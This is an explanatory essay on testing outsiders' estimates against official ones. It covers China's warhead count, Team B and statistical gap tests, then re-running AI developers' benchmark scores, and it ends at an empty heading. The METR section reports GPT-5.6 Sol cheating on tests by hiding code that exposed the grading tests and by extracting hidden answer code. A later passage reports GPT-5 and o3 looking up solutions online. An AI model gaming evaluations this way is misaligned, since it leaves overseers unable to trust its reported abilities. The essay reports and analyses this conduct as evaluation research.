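An outsider's estimate can be further from the truth than the official figure it challenges. Two American examples are a government-appointed panel's 1976 review of Soviet strength and a university project's 2011 count of China's warheads. Both pointed to a much larger threat than the official estimates did.

### Three thousand warheads in Chinese tunnels

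After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, had his students study China's missile forces. They used satellite pictures, Chinese military documents and even television dramas that the missile force produced. In December 2009 China announced that it had dug 5,000 kilometres of tunnels since 1985. Karber then suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, at least ten times most other estimates.

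Karber gave one reason for the figure of 3,000 warheads in a radio interview, Talk of the Nation's *Team Ignites Debate Over China's Nuclear Tunnels* (2011). Chinese military writings called for about a mile between missiles in a tunnel, and there were 3,000 miles of tunnel. But a minimum spacing gives only the largest number of missiles that would fit. To get 3,000 warheads, an analyst must also assume that China filled every mile and put a nuclear warhead on every missile. Karber described a typical complex as ten kilometres of tunnel with about ten exits, so that a launcher could enter by one and leave by another. Such a complex works best if most of it is empty. A Carnegie Endowment commentary offered a rival explanation, that China feared attack and had dug long tunnels to protect a small force.

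Karber also showed a slide with a figure of 2,350 warheads, which he attributed to Chinese sources. Kulacki (2011), in *Research in the Internet Age*, found that these were blog posts asking about a rumour. Gregory Kulacki, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, went to Hong Kong to find the magazine article that the bloggers mentioned, from a 1995 issue of *The Trend*. He then found a 1986 article in a British journal by Bradley Hahn, an American naval officer. Kulacki (2011), in *The Sources of Karber's Sources*, compared how the two divided China's arsenal:

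| Type of weapon | Hahn, 1986 | *The Trend*, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs | 44% | 40% |
| Strategic missiles | 34% | 34% |
| Tactical missiles | 20% | 25% |
| Mines | 2% | 1% |

Kulacki concluded that the magazine had probably copied Hahn's numbers and updated them. Karber had said in an email that the figure reportedly came from a leaked Chinese military document. Jeffrey Lewis, the founder of Arms Control Wonk, traced that story to a 1990s online discussion in which a mathematics professor misremembered the magazine article. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011), the article mentions no such document. One of the blog posts on Karber's slide quoted Hahn by name. The "Chinese" figure was therefore probably an old American estimate.

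The critics also argued that, wherever the number came from, China had too little plutonium for 3,000 warheads. Lewis cited leaked US government estimates that China had produced 1.7 to 2.8 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, and assumed 4 to 8 kg per warhead. At 4 kg each, 2.8 tonnes is enough for 700 warheads, and the midpoints of both ranges give 375. Kristensen, in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, calculated that 3,000 thermonuclear warheads would need 9 to 12 tonnes.

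Karber replied that such estimates assumed China had stopped military production in 1991 and had never diverted plutonium from civilian reactors. He pointed out that China had kept an unused underground reactor complex secret for 25 years. These are good reasons to widen the margin of error. But China would have needed more than three times the highest leaked estimate, and Karber offered no evidence that it had produced so much. He also said he did not know, or claim to know, how many warheads China had, although some headlines reported the figure of 3,000 as a finding.

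Later estimates are far below 3,000. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, gives the Pentagon's latest figure as the low 600s through 2024. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* reports a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate of about 620. Even after years of rapid growth, China has about a fifth of the warheads that Karber suggested it might have had in 2011. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists was right about the stockpile, but he also wrote that "no vast warhead expansion is in sight". Ten years later, his organisation helped reveal three new fields of missile silos in China.

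China has published no warhead count that could settle the matter, and Lewis acknowledged that he and other private analysts relied heavily on US government estimates. Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (2026) that those estimates are too low. He cites a 2019 estimate that China had enough material for 3,878 warheads and a 2021 estimate of 860 to 1,300 from plutonium alone. He also doubts the Pentagon's statement that warhead production has slowed, because China is still loading missiles into silos. That is a reasonable basis for questioning the current total, but he gives no direct evidence for attributing the Pentagon's figures to Chinese disinformation, biased analysis or both.

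### Team B

In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought American intelligence was underestimating Soviet progress in strategic weapons. It proposed that outsiders examine the same secret data and write a competing assessment. The CIA's director, William Colby, put off the proposal, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976. The organisers set up three panels, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the objectives panel, led by Professor Richard Pipes.

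The panel's report, which the CIA has released as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), says that the organisers deliberately chose members known to take "a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the intelligence agencies did. The panel's task was to find out whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates implied. It had twelve weeks at most, and concluded that the agencies had consistently underestimated the Soviet effort.

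The CIA had just cut its estimate of the Backfire bomber's range, but Team B argued that the range without refuelling hardly mattered, because every Backfire seen so far had equipment for refuelling in flight. It admitted that the Soviet Union had no sizeable tanker fleet and had practised refuelling very little, but pointed to a transport aircraft that might become a tanker. It also forecast perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984.

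Records available after the Cold War supported the CIA on the bomber's range. An online encyclopedia article, *Team B*, calls the panel's forecasts of Soviet growth, including Backfire production, wildly wrong, and quotes the scholar Raymond Garthoff's judgement that virtually all the panel's criticisms were mistaken. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, a hostile account, cites the historian Anne Hessing Cahn, who found that growth in Soviet military spending was slowing just as Team B described an intense build-up. Some CIA estimates that the panel considered too low were in fact too high.

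The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) criticised the procedure without judging whose estimates were correct. The committee approved of outside review and found that the two technical panels had contributed constructively. But it said the choice of members for the panel on objectives had "predetermined" that panel's result. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker.

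Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults the panel identified, such as rivalry between agencies and judging each weapon in isolation, still affect American assessments. The panel also accused official analysts of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, a danger in any such estimate. The Senate committee agreed that the official discussion of Soviet aims was too short to be useful. An analyst can accept these criticisms and still reject the panel's conclusions, because finding a fault in an estimate does not show which way the estimate is wrong.

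### Recurring faults

| Fault | Example | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence chosen because it was available | Blog posts about Chinese warheads | The analyst cannot say what is missing |
| One hidden assumption that carries the result | One nuclear missile per mile of tunnel | A plausible change to one input changes the answer several times over |
| A criterion no system could meet | Treating unseen missile parts as hidden ones | Nobody can say what evidence would count the other way |
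| A reputation tied to one answer | Team B's membership | Earlier statements predict the conclusion |
| Circular sourcing | Hahn's figures returning as Chinese ones | Supposedly separate sources share an odd detail or a mistake |

A simple check is often enough to test easily available evidence. Karber's group identified a valley near Kunming as a base for large mobile missiles, apparently relying on a post in a Chinese web forum. Kristensen laid a picture of the launcher over the satellite image and found that the roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow for it. Official analysts have better material, but they can also favor evidence because it is easy to obtain. Team B accused them of relying on satellite pictures and intercepted signals because these were easier to measure than Soviet intentions.

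Theodore Postol's very low estimate of Iron Dome's effectiveness depended on an assumption about the angles from which an interceptor could destroy a warhead. The charge that he and George Lewis had set an impossible criterion for Patriot was largely unfounded, but Team B's forecast for Soviet mobile missiles was hard to test. Team B expected the Soviet Union to hide parts that could turn the SS-20, a medium-range missile, into an intercontinental one, so the forecast would fit the evidence equally well whether or not satellites detected such parts.

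A strong prior opinion is a reason to check someone's work, but it does not make the work wrong. Jeffrey Lewis had ridiculed an earlier version of the Chinese warhead figure long before Karber used it, but Lewis's plutonium calculation was sound.

### Reporting an estimate

1. **List the sources of error.** The list should include those that have no number attached, such as a possible secret reactor.
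2. **Vary each input.** Change the doubtful inputs one at a time and then together, and print the results.
3. **State the rival explanations.** For each one, say what evidence would distinguish it from the preferred explanation. Karber thought many of the tunnels held spare missiles, some of them conventional, which would weaken the link between tunnel length and warheads.
4. **Let the official side answer before publication.** The Senate committee showed its draft to members of Team B, checked the record again and accepted some of their comments. An analyst can set a deadline and print the reply without having to agree with it.
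5. **Release the data and calculations.** Kulacki (2011), in *The September 1995 Trend Magazine Article*, posted an image of the original article so that others could read it. Sam Lair was able to repeat Fetter and Wright's estimate for Tel Aviv partly because they had published their list of impacts.

Lewis's plutonium calculation shows why the second step is useful. He called 700 warheads an extreme upper limit, but he calculated that limit from the leaked government range. He also gave a wider range of 2 to 5 tonnes from open sources.

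| Plutonium produced | Warheads at 8 kg each | Warheads at 4 kg each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 tonnes | 213 | 425 |
| 2.8 tonnes | 350 | 700 |
| 5 tonnes | 625 | 1,250 |

The true upper limit could therefore be well above 700. Kristensen's figures imply only 3 to 4 kg per warhead, and at 3 kg the 5 tonnes would be enough for about 1,670 warheads. But no combination comes close to 3,000, so the conclusion still holds even though the original limit was too low.

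### Comparing two figures

When an estimate differs from an official figure, the analyst needs to know whether the gap is larger than the errors could explain. The usual method divides the gap by the combined standard error, a measure of how far the two figures would typically differ by chance:

gap in standard errors = difference ÷ √(error of first² + error of second²)

The 2021 estimate of Trinity's yield was 24.8 kt, plus or minus 2, while the official figure was 21 kt. If the 2 is one standard error and the official figure is exact, the gap is:

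(24.8 − 21) ÷ 2 = 1.9 standard errors

If errors follow the normal bell curve, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6 per cent of the time. But the official figure was an estimate too, and the chemists who revised it doubted that it was accurate to within 10 per cent. Taking 10 per cent, or 2.1 kt, as its standard error reduces the gap to:

3.8 ÷ √(2² + 2.1²) ≈ 1.3 standard errors

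Chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in five.

"Plus or minus" can mean different things. Some scientists use it for one standard error either side of the estimate, a range that covers the true value about 68 per cent of the time if the method has no bias. Others use it for a 95 per cent range, which is about twice as wide. It can also mark outside limits, as it did in the Los Alamos estimate for Hiroshima.

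| Meaning of "plus or minus 2" | Official figure exact | Official figure with a 2.1 kt error |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 95 per cent range | 3.8 | 1.6 |

A gap of 3.8 standard errors would arise by chance about once in 7,000 times, so a reader who guesses the meaning can reach the wrong conclusion. The formula also assumes that the two errors are independent. It covers only the errors entered into it, so it would not account for site bias if a seismologist had ignored it.

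#### When to call a figure unsupported or refuted

A practical test for an unsupported figure is whether the evidence offered for it would look much the same if the figure were wrong. The analyst does not need a better number to apply this test. To call the figure refuted, the analyst should be able to show that:

- the claim is complete enough to test;
- the independent evidence differs from it by more than the combined errors allow;
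- the difference remains when each doubtful input takes any plausible value;
- no reasonable rival explanation would reconcile the two.

For a measured quantity, a common minimum for disputing an official figure is a gap of two standard errors, which chance alone produces about one time in 20. Three is safer for a serious accusation, such as a treaty violation. Disputing a count may not require this calculation, as with the Army's 96 per cent claim for Patriot.

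By this rule, the 2021 estimate does not refute the 21 kt figure for Trinity, although the 2021 estimate is probably better. Kulacki traced the sources of the claim that China had 3,000 warheads in 2011 and showed that it was unsupported. The plutonium estimates refute the claim on the public evidence, though proof of a large hidden supply would reopen the question. Karber's wording was harder to refute, because he said only that China might have that many.

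### The cost of publishing

Postol's first article on Patriot, published in the winter of 1991–92, led to a security investigation of him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Patriot Critic Says Pentagon Attempted to Intimidate Him* reports that Raytheon officials said he had used classified material. Postol worked part-time as a government consultant with access to secrets and had attended two classified briefings on Patriot at Raytheon. He denied using anything from the briefings and said his research came entirely from public videotape and newspaper stories. He accused the Army and Raytheon of trying to intimidate him into silence.

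The government classified the article as secret after a journal had published it. The classification had been lifted by April 1992, according to a notice of Science's *More controversy over Patriot missile critic* (1992). Classifying a published article could make people afraid to discuss it, though it could do little to keep the article from an enemy.

Postol had the same problem in 2000, when he wrote to John Podesta at the White House alleging scientific fraud in the missile defence programme. The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, which ran the programme, classified his letter. According to GAO's *DOD Security Classification* (2001), three security investigators then came to his office without an appointment, which he called another attempt at intimidation. GAO concluded in *DOD Officials Acted in Accordance With Executive Order* that the review followed the rules, and noted that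 he had enclosed documents similar to classified ones. Officials had a legitimate reason to investigate that, but an investigation that follows the rules can still discourage an analyst, especially one whose job depends on a security clearance. An analyst who keeps a public source for every number has a way to answer the accusation.

The argument for secrecy is that some re-estimates help an adversary. A study of why interceptors miss may show an enemy what kind of decoy to build, and a map of recent impacts carries the same risk as the satellite images withheld in 2026. Skilled analysts can also find things in public data that a poorer country's intelligence service would miss.

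However, an adversary can usually watch the same videos and often knows more about his own missiles than any outsider does. Legislators and voters, who pay for the weapons, depend most on published estimates. Secrecy also does not explain why the Army did not defend its Patriot figures. Sullivan and colleagues noted that no official or organisation in that dispute had ever claimed to need a closed session to explain its findings.

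This reply works well for old tests and overall success rates, but less well for the exact locations of the previous night's missile strikes. An analyst can publish the rate and the method immediately and withhold the coordinates until they are no longer useful for aiming. Other analysts cannot fully check the count until then, so the first report should give the date when the coordinates will be published.

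## Re-running AI developers' test scores

An analyst cannot repeat Iraq's 1991 missile attacks with better cameras, but can repeat most tests of an AI model that is on public sale. The usual test is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, often as a single percentage. To check one, an analyst fills in much the same fields as for a missile defence claim and runs the test again:

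1. Choose the same model version, including the setting for how long it reasons before it answers.
2. Use the same questions, since a score on part of a benchmark may differ from a score on all of it.
3. Match the harness, including any tools or memory it gives the model.
4. Allow the same number of attempts. A developer can raise a score by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer.
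5. Grade the answers by the same rule.

### Developers' scores on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Its compilers kept only questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The research group Epoch AI ran it on leading models from eight developers and compared the results with the published scores.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
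|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the largest was one standard error. The published score for Mistral Large came from another evaluator because Mistral had not reported one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, has since scored two of the other models, GPT-5 at 86.9 and DeepSeek R1 at 72.6. Each score is close to the two earlier ones for that model.

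#### The sampling error

A model's score would change somewhat if the benchmark contained 198 different questions of the same kind. The standard error measures how much:

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions)

For a score of 96 per cent, or 190 correct answers:

√(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 198) ≈ 0.014

The standard error is therefore 1.4 percentage points, and the 95 per cent range is about 93 to 99. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a score of 95.5 ± 1.5, which matches this formula, so its "plus or minus" means one standard error. Repeating the same questions reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't remove the chance error from the benchmark's selection of questions.

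The formula wrongly gives a perfect score zero uncertainty. CAISI gives GPT-5.5 "100.0 ± 0.0" on a set of 30 mathematics problems. By Wilson's method, 30 correct answers out of 30 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 89 per cent.

Epoch AI's comparison would have missed small exaggerations. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a difference had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. This test is lenient because the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions. The choice of questions therefore affected both scores equally, and a smaller gap could still be real. The seven scores that came from developers average 1.1 points above Epoch AI's, a difference that could be due to chance or slightly better settings and is too small to mislead a buyer.

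### Claims that outsiders could not verify

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, an audit presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. It tested whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Only about 13 claims (21 per cent) passed. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat the test.

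Epoch AI tested whether some scores were accurate, and Chaudhury tested whether developers had published enough for others to check. The two results are compatible because a score can be accurate even if the developer omits the test settings. Epoch AI also chose a benchmark that is easy to check, since GPQA's questions are public and multiple-choice. Developers know that outsiders will rerun this benchmark, so they have little to gain by exaggerating their scores on it. Epoch AI's results are therefore weak evidence about scores on tests that outsiders cannot rerun.

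The 79 per cent of claims that failed Chaudhury's audit are unsupported by their own documents, but the audit does not show that they are false. He presented it as a proof of concept, so the percentage describes his sample and may not hold for developers' claims in general.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found similar gaps in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It checked the reports against a standard for describing chemical and biological tests. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the paper's summary, but none met the other seven. No report fully described its elicitation, the effort put into getting the model's best performance.

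One example shows how a missing detail can change a conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models find the faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer to each question, but SecureBio, which created the test, recommends asking for every correct answer. Under that stricter rule, SecureBio scored o3 at 44 per cent and o1 at 35. OpenAI's scores showed no progress between the two models, possibly because the easier format could not separate them. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI was not hiding a better method.

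Reed and colleagues had a similar problem in their own comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had. The researchers disclosed this under their chart, but a reader who looked only at the bars would overrate the model.

### One model with two harnesses

A harness affects long tasks more than single questions, because it controls what the model can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both results on the same day in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

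The dispute had begun with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8 per cent on the official leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to two features of the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and a few notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises a long record instead of dropping parts of it. On the benchmark's public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

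OpenAI had an obvious interest in a harness that suited its models. ARC Prize's own runs with Astra, on games that are not public, nevertheless confirmed that these settings make a large difference:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
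| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of effort. Changing the harness adds 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The adapter was also cheaper, at $18,817 for the best run compared with $26,098. With the Standard harness, the model did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort. ARC Prize does not explain this odd result, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences in that column.

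Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the first came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage made this comparison. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still eight times Sol's score. OpenAI's launch announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize specifies that this result came from the adapter.

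ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing developers because every model gets the same simple interface. The adapter score better reflects what a customer can get from Astra, since OpenAI uses the same settings in its products. Comparing Astra's score in its own adapter with a rival's score in the Standard harness would be useful for neither purpose.

The 62.7 per cent score is based on how many moves the model needs compared with how many people needed, though it is easy to misread as the share of games solved. ARC Prize says humans can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would score only 48 per cent.

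### How to count cheating

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on a scoring decision. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures a task's length by recording how long a skilled person takes to complete it.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests, and METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in an early submission that revealed the tests METR would use to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

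| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR usually counts attempts that involve cheating as failures. This may understate the model's ability, because it assumes that the model could not have solved any of the tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as successes assumes that it could have solved them all. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The remaining data constrain the estimate so little that its upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

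METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, partly from the long-term trend and partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its judgement rests in part on the developer's own figures. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

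An evaluator who records only the final scores will miss most cheating. When CAISI read the transcripts of its tests on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online and one in which o3 had. Evaluators can address this by reading what the model did, blocking its internet access where the task allows, and publishing the scores with and without the suspect attempts.

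### Broken test questions

A benchmark can also be wrong about which answers are correct. SWE-bench Pro takes tasks from the histories of real software projects. A model has to write code that adds a feature, and hidden tests check whether the code works. On the 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to each task, put the number at 249, or 34.1 per cent. They found four main kinds of fault:

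- The tests reject correct code because it differs in some detail that the instructions never mentioned.
- The instructions leave out a requirement that the tests check.
- The tests check too little, so incomplete code passes.
- The instructions point the model towards the wrong behaviour.

Three of these faults mainly lower a model's score, and weak tests raise it. A simple count shows that the errors do not all run one way. A pass rate of 80.3 per cent is 587 tasks. By the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones:

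587 − (731 − 249) = 105

If the lower count of 200 broken tasks is right, the model passed at least 56 of them. It may have done so by writing incomplete code that weak tests accepted, guessing an unstated requirement, or already having the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

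The published score therefore places the model's pass rate on sound tasks only somewhere between 70 and 100 per cent. The model passed 338 of the 482 sound tasks if it passed all 249 broken ones, and every sound task if it passed only 105 broken ones. Rerunning the benchmark would reproduce the 80.3 per cent without narrowing that range.

OpenAI used its own AI agents to audit a benchmark on which its own models compete. But the finding was embarrassing for the company. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro because models had seen the older test's tasks in training. OpenAI has now withdrawn that advice. The true number of broken tasks could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

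### Government tests of Chinese models

Several Chinese developers release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, so a foreign government can test them without the developer's cooperation. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published a series of such evaluations.

| Models tested | Published | Capability tests | Main result |
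|---|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models | September 2025 | 13 performance benchmarks | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 8 benchmarks | Behind GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on software and cyber tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 9 benchmarks | About 8 months behind the US frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 9 benchmarks | Similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 |
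| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2 cyber tests | Well behind the best US models |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared the first three with four American models on 19 benchmarks, including security tests. The largest differences were in security. When given a common *jailbreak*, a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

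#### Two accounts of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond when it ran the model on its own computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and it did not accuse DeepSeek of inventing scores.

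The difference came mostly from the choice of benchmarks. These are CAISI's scores:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
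| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's model matched or beat Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but fell well behind in the last three rows. On software, it trailed Opus by 5 points on the public test and 16 on the private one, PortBench. Training the model too closely on public tests would produce this pattern, but PortBench also tests a different skill, translating a program into another language. CAISI has described the hacking benchmark as public, so the use of private tests alone cannot explain the weak results.

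To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then puts ability on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so the odds differ by a factor of:

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

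GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. The eight-month gap depends on CAISI weighting hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. A buyer who needs only mathematics would find almost no gap. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which guards well against picking those that favoured American models.

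#### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The developer of GLM-5.2, Z.ai, claimed that it was the strongest open-weight model on standard coding benchmarks, with ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for similar amounts of computing. CAISI thought the first claim was probably right. The second looks doubtful. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 ± 4.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 ± 4.0:

(60.7 − 41.7) ÷ √(4.5² + 4.0²) ≈ 3.2 standard errors

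The gap was 4.7 standard errors on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, so it does not depend on a secret test. CAISI limited every model to the same computing budget per task, but the models may have used different amounts of it, so the claim's condition remains partly untested. CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt wording for the mathematics questions because scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

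CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly assessed Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, and published results a week later. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model got no further than partial attacks on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, while the best models took full control in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

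Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, and the most successful model did so in seven. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent intervals for their success rates are wide, at about 2 to 40 per cent and 40 to 89 per cent. The network had no defenders. The institutes called the assessment preliminary and based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on one benchmark.

Kimi K3 did better in a private ranking. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July and ninth by September, after rivals released newer models. The ranking covers general ability, so it doesn't conflict with a poor result in hacking.

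#### The tester's own interest

CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. MeriTalk notes that CAISI called the results preliminary and said including a model was not an endorsement.

CAISI has also published results that do not support Lutnick's message. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark, 93.1 to 91.8. In 2025 CAISI found an American model 35 per cent cheaper than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. These results, and the agreement on GPQA, suggest that CAISI measures honestly.

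Political interest may have more influence over what the government publishes and when. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the government kept the results internal for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do. He wants regular testing partly to justify restrictions on Chinese models, and that purpose would give the tester another reason to find faults.

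In a November 2026 report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that the models can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". That may be true, but good results on ordinary tests can't be evidence against it. To make the claim testable, its supporters would have to say which other test would reveal the difference.

Outsiders can check only part of CAISI's work. They can download the Chinese models and run the public benchmarks, but PortBench is secret, for good reason. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry benchmark with the government, says that models learn tests that circulate widely. (CAISI had by then become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) His company benefits from demand for private tests, but the contamination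 of SWE-bench Verified supports his point.

Rerunning even the public benchmarks would be useful. In its report of 8 July, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 ± 0.9 on ExploitBench, the test of browser flaws. The joint assessment two weeks later gave it 24 per cent, nearly three standard errors higher, without explaining the change. An outsider could rerun GLM-5.2 to check which score is more accurate. The American models are harder to check, because CAISI tested them with some safeguards switched off and the public cannot buy those versions.

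## AI claims that outsiders cannot test directly

Outsiders cannot rerun tests on an unreleased model, watch a training run inside a company's data centre, measure AI's share of the company's research, or try out an army's targeting software. They can still check whether the stated figures are physically possible, examine any results the developer publishes, or seek access to the company.

### Training figures and chip speeds

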